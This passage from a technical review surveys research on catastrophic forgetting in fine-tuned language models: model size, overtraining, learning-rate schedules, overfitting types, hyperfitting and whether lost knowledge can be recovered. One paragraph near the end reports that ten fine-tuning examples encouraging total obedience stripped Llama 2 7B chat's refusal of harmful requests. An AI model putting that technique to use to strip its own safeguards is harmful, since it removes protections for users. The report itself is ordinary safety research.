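However, a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the larger models in these comparisons were also pretrained on fewer tokens. The results fit the capacity argument, which concerns tokens per parameter, but they don't isolate the effect of size. Bethune and colleagues' fitted law, in which damage also shrinks with size, has a similar problem.

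An older, much-cited study found the opposite, that larger models forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023; not the team behind *Two Timescales of Forgetting*) fine-tuned BLOOMZ models of 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the base model's score, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the drop was 9.5% for the smallest model and 18.4% for the largest.

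But guessing gives about 25% on MMLU, and all the models ended between 23.8% and 25.6%. The smallest had started at 27.2% and so had almost nothing to lose, while the largest had started at 33.1%. Luo and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Their reading comprehension results allow a better check, because the models ended further above chance:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Forgetting as reported | Share of above-chance score lost |
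|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 36.8% | 27.3% | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 42.7% | 30.1% | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3B | 48.3% | 31.4% | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 48.8% | 33.1% | 26.8% | 66% |

The last column subtracts the 25% that guessing would give from both scores. By this measure, the smallest model lost the largest share of its ability, and the largest model lost the smallest share. The largest model also had the highest final score on all three groups of tests (knowledge, reasoning and reading). The finding that larger models forget more therefore depends on counting the points that any model would get by guessing.

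Another possible explanation is that the larger models forgot more because they learned the new tasks better. The published task scores don't support this for the two largest models, which finished within 1.7 points of each other on all five tasks. The 7.1-billion-parameter model also had less to learn on text simplification, where it gained only 2 points while the 3-billion-parameter model gained 9. However, these scores measure similarity to reference answers, so the models' task losses could have differed, and the paper doesn't report these scores for the two smallest models.

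Later comparisons give mixed results. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) finds much less forgetting in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 500-million-parameter one. *CapTrack* (2026) reports no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* shows that a 14-billion-parameter model can also forget catastrophically, but that with suitable settings it can learn about as much with little or no forgetting, so training settings can matter more than size.

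### When more pretraining makes a worse model

OLMo-1B is a 1-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies saved throughout its pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned several of these copies to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for each. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned model did not. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, the school science test. Overall, it did only as well as a copy pretrained on half as many tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

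When the same copies were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, those with more pretraining did better on the new task, not worse, but some of their older abilities declined more.

The checkpoints all came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens. To separate the two effects, the researchers pretrained their own small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of C4, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then fine-tuned these models on six datasets.

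At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, more pretraining always meant a larger rise in C4 perplexity. If the learning rate was high enough, the perplexity after fine-tuning followed a U shape, first falling and then rising as pretraining got longer. These invented losses show how that happens:

| Pretraining tokens | Base model's loss | Rise from fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
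| 8 billion | 3.60 | 0.10 | 3.70 |
| 32 billion | 3.45 | 0.15 | 3.60 |
| 128 billion | 3.35 | 0.35 | 3.70 |

The second model forgets more than the first in every row, but it still ends up better in all except the third because it started so much better. In the third row, the extra forgetting cancels the benefit of the extra pretraining. A model that forgets more is therefore not necessarily a worse choice for fine-tuning.

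A lower fine-tuning learning rate can offset a model's greater sensitivity, provided the model still learns the task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each task and model, C4 perplexity still eventually rose with longer pretraining on four of the six datasets.

They also added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and C4 perplexity again followed a U shape. With more noise, perplexity began rising after less pretraining.

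Noise doesn't use any of the model's capacity, so a shortage of capacity can't directly cause this damage. The two explanations may still be related, because a model that stores more information in its weights may also need those weights to be more precise. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also finds that longer pretraining can make language models less stable during fine-tuning.

Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B's decline began at around 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point, so this result doesn't show that larger models are immune.

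### Why a better model can be more fragile

Springer and colleagues explain the U shape with a much simpler system, a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in a row. It is pretrained to reproduce a target matrix, which can be split into d separate features with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Earlier work had shown that such a network, starting from small weights, learns the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

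Suppose that after pretraining, random noise with standard deviation γ is added to every weight. If the network has learned n features instead of n − 1, its average pretraining loss after the noise changes as follows:

loss with n features − loss with n − 1 features ≥ (2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

The right-hand side expands to 2dγ²σₙ − σₙ². The first term is the error added because the network now relies on additional weights that the noise can disturb. The second is the error removed by learning the feature. Learning a strong feature therefore reduces the total error, but learning a weak one, with σₙ below 2dγ², increases it, and it would have been better to stop pretraining before the network learned it.

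With 100 features and noise of 0.05, for example, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 can reduce the loss after noise by up to 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 increases it by at least 0.06. The remaining features are all weaker, so the loss keeps rising as they are learned. More noise raises the threshold, so the turning point comes earlier.

The theory assumes that the fine-tuning task uses the same features as pretraining, but at different strengths. A feature that the network never learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so the pretraining loss on it can't get worse. A learned feature moves to its new strength, which leaves a pretraining error equal to the square of the change in strength. If the new task needs the feature at more than twice its original strength, this error is larger than if the network had never learned the feature.

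The researchers prove that if the new task needs the weaker features to be sufficiently stronger, longer pretraining must eventually make the fine-tuned network worse at its original task. Penalizing movement away from the base model delays this, but the network then learns the new task less well.

The proof assumes that the model is fine-tuned only on the new task and that each of its features changes independently of the others. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeats the OLMo-1B experiment with a gradual transition from pretraining to fine-tuning, and with a constant share of pretraining examples mixed into the fine-tuning data. Both changes reduced the harm from long pretraining, so the harm depends partly on how the model is fine-tuned.

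### The learning rate at the end of pretraining

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining to get a better base model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, makes models fragile. In simple gradient descent, sharpness (the curvature of the loss) tends to rise to about 2 divided by the learning rate, the point beyond which training steps become unstable, so a lower learning rate allows greater sharpness.

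Two of the public models Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 billion, were pretrained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of training and decayed at the end. They estimated sharpness from how much random noise in the weights changed a model's predictions. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, even as the number of tokens grew, and rose steeply once the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

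This is hard to explain as a model gradually running out of capacity. But Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Learning-rate decay also can't easily account for everything in Springer and colleagues' small models, which all ended with a learning rate of zero. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, though, so the schedule could still cause some of the effect.

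Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence that capacity was not the limit in models like these. They compared pretraining with AdamW and with SAM, the method that favours flat regions, on 12 to 192 billion tokens. For 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code, SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining. Once the base loss had fallen to around 3.43 nats, further pretraining with AdamW made the models more fragile, while those pretrained with SAM kept improving. Models of the same size and base loss can therefore differ greatly in how much they forget, which capacity alone cannot explain.

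Their longest runs used 3,200 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the 17,000 in Marek and colleagues' Spanish experiment. Capacity may become the main limit only at ratios as extreme as 17,000, or when a penalty has already removed most of the other forgetting.

### Pretraining for what comes next

If the end of pretraining makes models fragile, one remedy is to leave out the decay. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, and compared them with models whose rate decayed in various ways. They fine-tuned all of them to follow instructions, trying a wide range of learning rates for each. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure:

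| Model | Difference in base loss (nats) | Difference in benchmark score before fine-tuning | Difference in benchmark score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2.5 trillion tokens in two stages | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In every case, the models with a constant learning rate did worse than those with decay before fine-tuning and better afterwards. Decay made the 1-billion-parameter models two to three times as sharp, and across the schedules, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning. But the gains from skipping decay are modest. Yano and colleagues also did not measure general loss after fine-tuning. A model without decay starts with a higher general loss (about 14% higher perplexity for the 8-billion-parameter model), so it could forget less and still predict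 ordinary text worse than a model with decay.

Two other experiments did measure general loss. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models at different learning rates, all to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. The models pretrained at higher rates forgot less. Watts and colleagues kept the learning-rate decay but varied its length. A decay lasting 20% of pretraining produced the best base model, but the models that forgot least relative to how much they learned had the shortest decay tested, 5%.

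Because SAM takes a lot of compute, Watts and colleagues also tried using it only during the decay, for the last 10% of pretraining. In the 60-million-parameter model, this kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the total compute. Their 1-billion-parameter model, also trained with SAM only in its final stage, averaged slightly lower on benchmarks before fine-tuning than with the standard method (42.9 against 43.2). But fine-tuning on a second set of mathematics problems did 22% less damage, and fine-tuning on instructions did 35% less.

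Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, may also help. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. In a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. They tested only how well the models learned new tasks, so stronger weight decay might improve learning without reducing forgetting.

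## Is rising general perplexity a kind of overfitting?

Whether rising general perplexity is overfitting depends on the definition, since people use the word for at least three problems: memorising training examples, over-specialising in one kind of text, and becoming overconfident. When general perplexity rises after training on a narrow task, the main problem is usually over-specialising, which can happen without any memorising.

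### Memorising, over-specialising and overconfidence

A model that memorises its training examples does better on them than on new examples of the same task, which is the textbook meaning of overfitting. If a model solves every sum in its training set but only 60% of new ones, it has memorised at least some of its answers.

A model that has over-specialised may solve new sums as well as the ones it trained on, but it predicts other kinds of text worse than before, which a test on held-out sums can't detect.

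An overconfident model gives its favourite answer too much probability. Its loss can then rise while its accuracy stays the same. Here is an invented example with 100 held-out sums, treating each answer as a single token:

| Checkpoint | Probability of the correct answer on the 90 sums it gets right | Probability of the correct answer on the 10 it gets wrong | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
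| Earlier | 0.80 | 0.15 | 90% | 0.39 |
| Later | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 90% | 0.92 |

The extra confidence lowers the loss by 0.22 nats on each of the 90 sums but raises it by 7.3 nats on each of the other 10. The average loss more than doubles, although accuracy hasn't changed.

Overconfidence raises loss especially sharply on ordinary text, where several next words are often plausible. Suppose three words could come next, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.03 nats. If its predictions shift to 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, its top choice is still the best guess, but its loss rises to 1.54 nats and its perplexity increases by two thirds.

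The three problems need different remedies. More distinct examples reduce memorising, but Bethune and colleagues found that larger fine-tuning datasets raised general loss further. Dividing all the logits by a constant after training can correct overconfidence without changing any top answer, but in Yang's models trained on mathematics it reversed almost none of the rise in general loss. Overconfidence that this scaling can correct therefore explains very little of the rise in those models.

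### Rising general loss without memorising

In a run of 2,000 steps with 64 random three-digit sums per step, most of the 128,000 sums would appear only once, so memorising couldn't explain a good result. General loss could still rise, because forgetting doesn't require memorising. Luo and colleagues' models forgot parts of their artificial grammar while training on new sequences at every step.

If the task is tiny, a generator may not produce new questions. There are only 81 ways to add two numbers from 1 to 9, so a random generator would produce nearly all of them within a few hundred examples. To test for memorising, one has to keep some of the additions out of the generator.

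The training loss, held-out task performance and general loss together suggest a diagnosis:

| Training loss | Held-out task performance | General loss | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Loss falls, accuracy rises | Flat | Learning without measurable damage |
| Falls | Loss falls, accuracy rises | Rises | Over-specialising |
| Falls towards zero | Loss rises, accuracy stalls far below training accuracy | Flat or rising | Memorising |
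| Falls towards zero | Loss rises, accuracy stays high | Flat or rising | Overconfidence on the task |
| Stays high | Accuracy stays low | Rises | A failed run that damaged the model without teaching it the task |

These problems can occur together. A rise in general loss may also include some overconfidence about ordinary words, which the three curves can't separate from other damage. It helps to also measure how often the model's top choice on ordinary text matches the actual next word. If this share falls, overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

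### Telling a rule from memory

A few correct answers on held-out sums don't prove that a model has learned a rule, because it could have produced them by chance or been able to add before training. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, describe software that tests for rule learning using the 81 single-digit additions. The software trains a small model on 57 of them and holds out the other 24. The manual reports no results.

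The strictest test uses an invented rule. The answer is the sum plus 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and the sum plus 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 gives 26 and 3 + 5 gives 17. One copy of the model trains on answers that follow this rule, and another trains on a control, where the same answers are shuffled among the additions so that they follow no rule. Both copies could get all 57 training additions right by memorising them. On the other 24, the control's score shows how many correct answers to expect from chance and memory alone. If the copy trained on the rule does no better on those 24, there is no evidence that it learned the rule.

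The toolkit also includes simpler rules, such as adding 18 to every sum. A model that had memorised the answer to 3 + 5 under that rule could get 5 + 3 right by ignoring the order of the numbers, but the same shortcut gives the wrong answer under the conditional rule.

With only 24 held-out additions, the results are imprecise. If the control got none right, the other copy would need at least five correct answers for the toolkit's one-sided Fisher exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

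The toolkit doesn't measure loss on ordinary text, so it can detect memorising but not over-specialising. Both copies train for the same number of steps, so measuring their general perplexity would show whether memorising arbitrary answers does more damage than learning a rule.

### When perplexity improves and the model gets worse

In *HPC-Coder*, Nichols, Marathe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned PolyCoder, a 2.7-billion-parameter model of source code, on about 50 million lines of C and C++ from scientific and parallel computing projects. During training, they repeatedly had the model write short functions from descriptions and tested whether the functions worked. After about 45,000 training samples, the model's performance on these tests began to decline, although its perplexity kept improving.

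Nichols and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting. This is plausible, because they measured perplexity only on the new code, while the tests may also have needed skills from pretraining. But they did not measure the loss on PolyCoder's original training data. The model could also have become better at continuing files from large projects without becoming better at turning a description into a working function. They chose 45,000 samples as the stopping point using the same tests on which they reported scores, so the scores may be slightly too favourable.

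### When held-out loss rises and the answers improve

Models trained to follow instructions have shown the opposite pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, first fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 passes over example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The model overfitted by held-out loss after the first pass, but more passes improved both people's ratings of its answers and its score from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers used that score to choose the final version.

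Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with answers, 400 of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In an appendix, they report that both perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples and the quality of the model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT, rose during training. They saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Because perplexity did not help them choose when to stop, they picked checkpoints by hand using 50 other prompts.

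A later study, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, shows both the benefit and its limit. It trained models on worked solutions for a fixed 51,200 updates, using either many examples once or fewer examples many times. These are average accuracies on two mathematics competitions and a science test:

| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
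| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

With more passes, Olmo's held-out loss rose substantially and its predictions became more confident, yet its accuracy more than doubled. Part of the gain came from completing more answers, since an unfinished solution has no final answer to mark. Models trained for one pass completed only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. The smaller Qwen model was most accurate after eight passes and lost more than half of that accuracy with further passes, so heavy repetition can eventually do harm.

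Held-out loss can still be a good guide to answer quality when the runs being compared are similar. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared 220 runs of two 8-billion-parameter models on four business tasks. Among runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size, lower held-out loss generally went with better answers, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The relationship did not hold between model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower losses on some tasks than Qwen models of similar size, but their answers received lower grades.

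Each of the 220 runs made only one pass through its data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the later stage of training, where InstructGPT and LIMA improved. In a separate experiment with more passes, O'Neill and colleagues found that held-out loss began to rise after about two. After that, answer quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. The training data may explain the difference from InstructGPT. O'Neill and colleagues had refined every example until it passed the same kind of evaluation they later used on the models, so loss may have tracked the graders' standards unusually closely.

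### Worse perplexity on general text, better writing

InstructGPT, LIMA and the repetition study measured loss on new examples of the fine-tuning material, so they don't show whether a rise in *general* perplexity can be harmless. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing this in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*. They trained models for 20 epochs on 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was nearly zero, and called this hyperfitting. The models then continued passages from Wikipedia, news and fiction, always choosing the most probable next token, and people compared the continuations with the original human text.

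The table shows perplexity on the opening 32 tokens of each passage, and how often people rated the model's continuation at least as good as the original:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rating before | Rating before, with random sampling | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

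Much of the improvement came from avoiding repetition. A model that always picks the most probable token often gets stuck repeating a phrase, and the usual remedy is to sample from several likely tokens. The larger model's rating was only 4.4 points higher with hyperfitting than with sampling. The hyperfitted models rarely copied their training data. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with it, and blocking such copying barely changed the ratings.

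Carlsson and colleagues attribute the high perplexity to overconfidence. In one news passage, the word after "Manchester" was "City". Llama 3.1 8B gave "United" a higher probability than "City" both before and after hyperfitting, but the probability of "City" fell from 21% to 2%, which raised the loss on that word from 1.6 to 3.9 nats.

Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied sharpness and forgetting) divided the original TinyLlama's logits by a constant to make it as confident as a hyperfitted copy. The rescaled model's writing was as repetitive as before. About 40% of the tokens in its texts were distinct, compared with 68% for the hyperfitted copy. The hyperfitted copy's top token differed from the original's 43% of the time. The share of top choices that matched the real next word stayed fairly stable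 during hyperfitting, so many predictions can change even when that share is steady.

The benefit also varies between models. When Li, Ding and colleagues hyperfitted all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, its rate of repeated word pairs fell only from 66.2% to 65.2%. They caution that their measures of variety don't test whether the text is coherent or factually accurate.

Hyperfitting shows that worse perplexity on ordinary text can accompany better writing, but only after training on prose. Sums contain no examples of how to continue a story or news report, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit from training on them. Asking people to compare prose from the base and fine-tuned models would test this directly.

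## Does higher perplexity mean that knowledge has been lost?

Higher perplexity does not by itself mean that a model has lost knowledge. In several experiments, abilities that seemed lost came back after retraining, a different prompt or a small change to the weights. But some of the lost ability did not return, especially after fine-tuning at high learning rates.

Perplexity can't settle the matter because it depends only on the probabilities a model gives by default. Fine-tuning may have overwritten the information, so that the weights no longer hold it. Or the information may still be there, but the model no longer uses it by default. Either would raise the loss on ordinary text, but they lead to different predictions:

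| Test | If fine-tuning overwrote the information | If the information is there but unused |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | No prompt brings it back | Some prompts bring it back |
| Quick retraining | The model learns no faster than one that never had the information | The model learns much faster, and even facts left out of the retraining return |
| Internal probes | A probe does no better than on a model that never had the information | A probe can read the information from the hidden states |

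A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as a count, from a model's hidden states. The retraining test is old. Psychologists have long distinguished stored memories from accessible ones, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* notes that early neural networks also showed "savings", meaning they relearned forgotten material faster than they had first learned it.

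A success on these tests is more informative than a failure. If one prompt brings an ability back, the model still had it, but if ten prompts fail, an eleventh might still work.

### A thin wrapper over an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues worked with small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a network's weights, so these models could count the a's in a string without training. Another model, with 3 million parameters, learned five kinds of task, including counting letters, on strings from an artificial grammar. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count b's.

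In some runs they built a shortcut into the fine-tuning data. For the grammar model, every string had exactly one more b than a, so it could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. They also varied how much the model had practised counting b's in pretraining. These are some of its results after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on test strings without the shortcut:

| Share of b's in pretraining counting problems | Shortcut in fine-tuning data | Accuracy on a's | Accuracy on b's |
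|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | Always | 17.5% | 0% |
| 30% | Never | 97.5% | 100% |
| 30% | Always | 41.2% | 19.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the model had counted a's almost perfectly in both cases. On strings with the shortcut, the model in the second row got 100% of the b's right, so it had evidently learned to add one to the number of a's. To do that, it must still have been counting a's internally, although its answers suggested that it had almost lost the ability.

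Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper, and they looked for it inside the models. Probes could usually recover the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning. They also deleted the neurons that seemed to raise the loss on counting a's the most. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved the counting of a's and worsened the counting of b's. In a compiled model fine-tuned with the shortcut, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60%.

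They then retrained the grammar model to count a's, at an even lower learning rate. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if the model had practised b's often in pretraining, but took about 3,000 steps if it had hardly practised them. A comparison model that had learned to count b's but not a's needed 4,500 steps, and managed it only at a higher learning rate. The paper's abstract describes revival "after only a few gradient steps", which fits the first case much better than the second. The grammar model's advantage over the comparison model was smallest in the second case, where fine-tuning had also done the most damage.

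Another of their experiments tested prompting. The pretraining data contained three markers that all meant "count". One appeared with a's, b's and c's, and the other two only with a's. After fine-tuning on b's with the shared marker, the model could no longer count a's when a problem began with that marker, but it counted them perfectly with either of the others, provided it had been trained on b's often enough in pretraining.

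### When the old ability did not come back

In the compiled models, revival depended on the learning rate. After fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, the counting model still attended to the a's, and very gentle retraining restored the old ability. After fine-tuning at 0.1, retraining failed. Another compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by first sorting the letters. Rates of 0.001 and above distorted its sorting step, and only 0.0001 left it intact. (These models used plain gradient descent with momentum, so the rates aren't comparable with those for Adam.)

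In the grammar model, the probes did worse only when the learning rate was higher and the model had very little earlier training on the new task. This is plausibly because a model that already has a useful ability needs only a small change to solve the task, while one without it has to learn a new one. A small base model that has rarely seen sums is closer to lacking the ability, so fine-tuning it on addition may do more than add a wrapper.

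Jain and colleagues also tested models of 91 million parameters trained to write children's stories. They fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, in one version by pairing requests for a twist with stories that had none. This raised the loss on stories with twists. They then retrained the models on such stories, alongside a control model whose pretraining had included no twists. The table shows how many of the generated stories had a twist, as judged by a classifier that was right 92% of the time:

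| Retraining steps | Model trained to ignore requests for twists | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The fine-tuned model and the control both started at 12%, but the fine-tuned model improved much faster. Its loss on stories with twists also fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Much of the rise in loss therefore did not come from lost knowledge of how twists work.

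### Topic and style against facts

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured how much topic, style and facts each contribute to a rise in loss on general text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. To separate the effects, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 web pages from C4, changing only one of these at a time. For example, ChatGPT rewrote an abstract about a rare tumour as a passage about financial fraud with the same structure, as a chatty version with the same facts, and as an academic version with false facts.

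Each pair of versions isolates one factor. If fine-tuning raises the loss on ordinary web pages much more than on the same pages in academic style, the difference comes from style. For facts, the comparison is:

ln (probability of true version / probability of false version) = loss on false version − loss on true version

Here each loss is the total over the passage. Both versions have the same topic and style, so a general change in how well the model predicts either one largely cancels out in the difference between the two losses. If that difference shrinks, the model has become worse at telling true statements from false ones.

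Topic and style accounted for most of the rise in loss on C4. The contribution from forgotten facts grew steadily with more fine-tuning but remained a small part of the total. Perplexity can rise while a fact survives. Suppose a base model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.60 and "Rome" at 0.02. If fine-tuning on sums moves half of all the probability to digits, those probabilities fall to 0.30 and 0.01. The loss on "Paris" rises by 0.69 nats, which doubles the perplexity at that position, but "Paris" is still 30 times as probable as "Rome".

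The shifts in topic and style were strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, where the model learned them from only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. At the start of a text, the model has little context, so its predictions depend mainly on its training. The shifts were much weaker after about 100 tokens, but they still added noticeably to the total because they kept growing with more training and most of a document's tokens come after that point.

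The shifts in topic and style also needed very little capacity. Zhang and Wu used LoRA to train a number of weights equal to only a few hundredths of a percent of those in the 7-billion-parameter model. The model picked up the new topic and style about as strongly as with full fine-tuning, but it learned far fewer of the new facts. This fits the idea that the shifts are a thin layer over mostly unchanged knowledge.

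A model can still lose many facts even if they account for only a small share of the loss. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a text depend on particular facts, and fine-tuning raises the loss on each of them by one nat. This adds only 0.02 nats to the average loss, but the damage to the model's knowledge could be severe. Zhang and Wu's split is therefore better for explaining the rise in perplexity than for measuring how much the model still knows. They also acknowledge that the three factors overlap, since technical terms belong to both content and style.

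Their result is compatible with Yang's finding that a fixed bonus or penalty for each token reversed almost none of the rise in perplexity in models trained on mathematics. A shift in style can favour different words in different sentences, which a fixed correction can't undo.

If a model infers its task from the opening of a text, fine-tuning may bias that inference towards the new task. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed this explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), and according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, they recovered lost capabilities by changing the prompt. Jain and colleagues' experiment with three markers is a small, controlled case of the same effect. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on sums might assign too much probability to digits at the start of every text, then predict better after a paragraph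 of ordinary prose.

### Facts that return without being taught again

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a retraining test that rules out simple relearning. They pretrained a model on statements giving six facts, such as birthday and employer, about each of 100,000 invented people. They then trained it to answer questions about these people, and later about 20,000 new ones.

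Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the new ones. To test whether the model still held the facts, the researchers took copies of it from different points in training, retrained each for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The copies from the first 150 steps recovered nearly 100% accuracy, and even the copy from the end of training recovered 96%.

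Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers it was tested on. The model must have kept them from its earlier training. Zheng and colleagues call this apparent loss of knowledge spurious forgetting, and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to the task.

The result comes from favourable conditions. The learning rate was very low, the model evidently had room for the new people, and both tasks used the same kind of question. The recovery was also not especially quick, since half of the original questions covered about 50,000 people.

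*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a model recovering old facts without retraining on old material. In a small transformer trained on facts about invented people, recall of some old facts fell to 12%. Yet for 86% of these facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the possible answers from its own part of the vocabulary. New answers, rather than other old ones, had displaced the correct answers. Recall partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then declined more slowly.

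The paper also tests OLMo 2 1B by editing its weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix, and one can split that change into simple patterns, called singular directions, and rank them by size. The researchers removed the largest from each matrix, about 15% of a typical change by squared size. As a control, they removed a random pattern of the same size. The table shows recall of the old facts, which was 87% before fine-tuning:

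| New facts about | Steps | Fine-tuned model | Largest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The same edit kept the loss on a sample of ordinary text close to its original value, whereas fine-tuning alone raised it. This is the most direct evidence here that general loss can rise because of a shared shift rather than the separate erosion of many facts, though the sample was small, at about 33,000 tokens.

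At step 400, the edit reduced recall of the new facts from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. But it did more than reverse some of the training. When the edited model recalled 34% of the new product facts, it still recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with only 73% for the unedited model at the same recall of the new facts.

The researchers found each direction by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning, so the edit uses the base model's weights. Removing these directions puts back a little of the original model, and the result therefore does not strictly prove that the fine-tuned weights alone still held every fact. But if fine-tuning had damaged hundreds of facts independently, removing one direction per matrix would be unlikely to restore so many of them.

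### The case for real loss

A model that quickly relearns a skill can be learning it anew. In Jain and colleagues' story experiment, the model that had never seen twists went from 12% to 31% in 30 steps, a little under half of the fine-tuned model's gain. Without this control, the fine-tuned model's entire gain would have looked like recovery.

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat on ten examples that encouraged total obedience, and its rate of resisting harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. The model may have kept its earlier safety training, but a model without safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

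Probes need controls too, because a probe is trained on its own data and may learn to compute an answer that the model never computes. For the stories, Jain and colleagues compared their probes with probes on the model pretrained without twists. Fine-tuning had removed only a little of the information about twists, and less at the lower learning rate.

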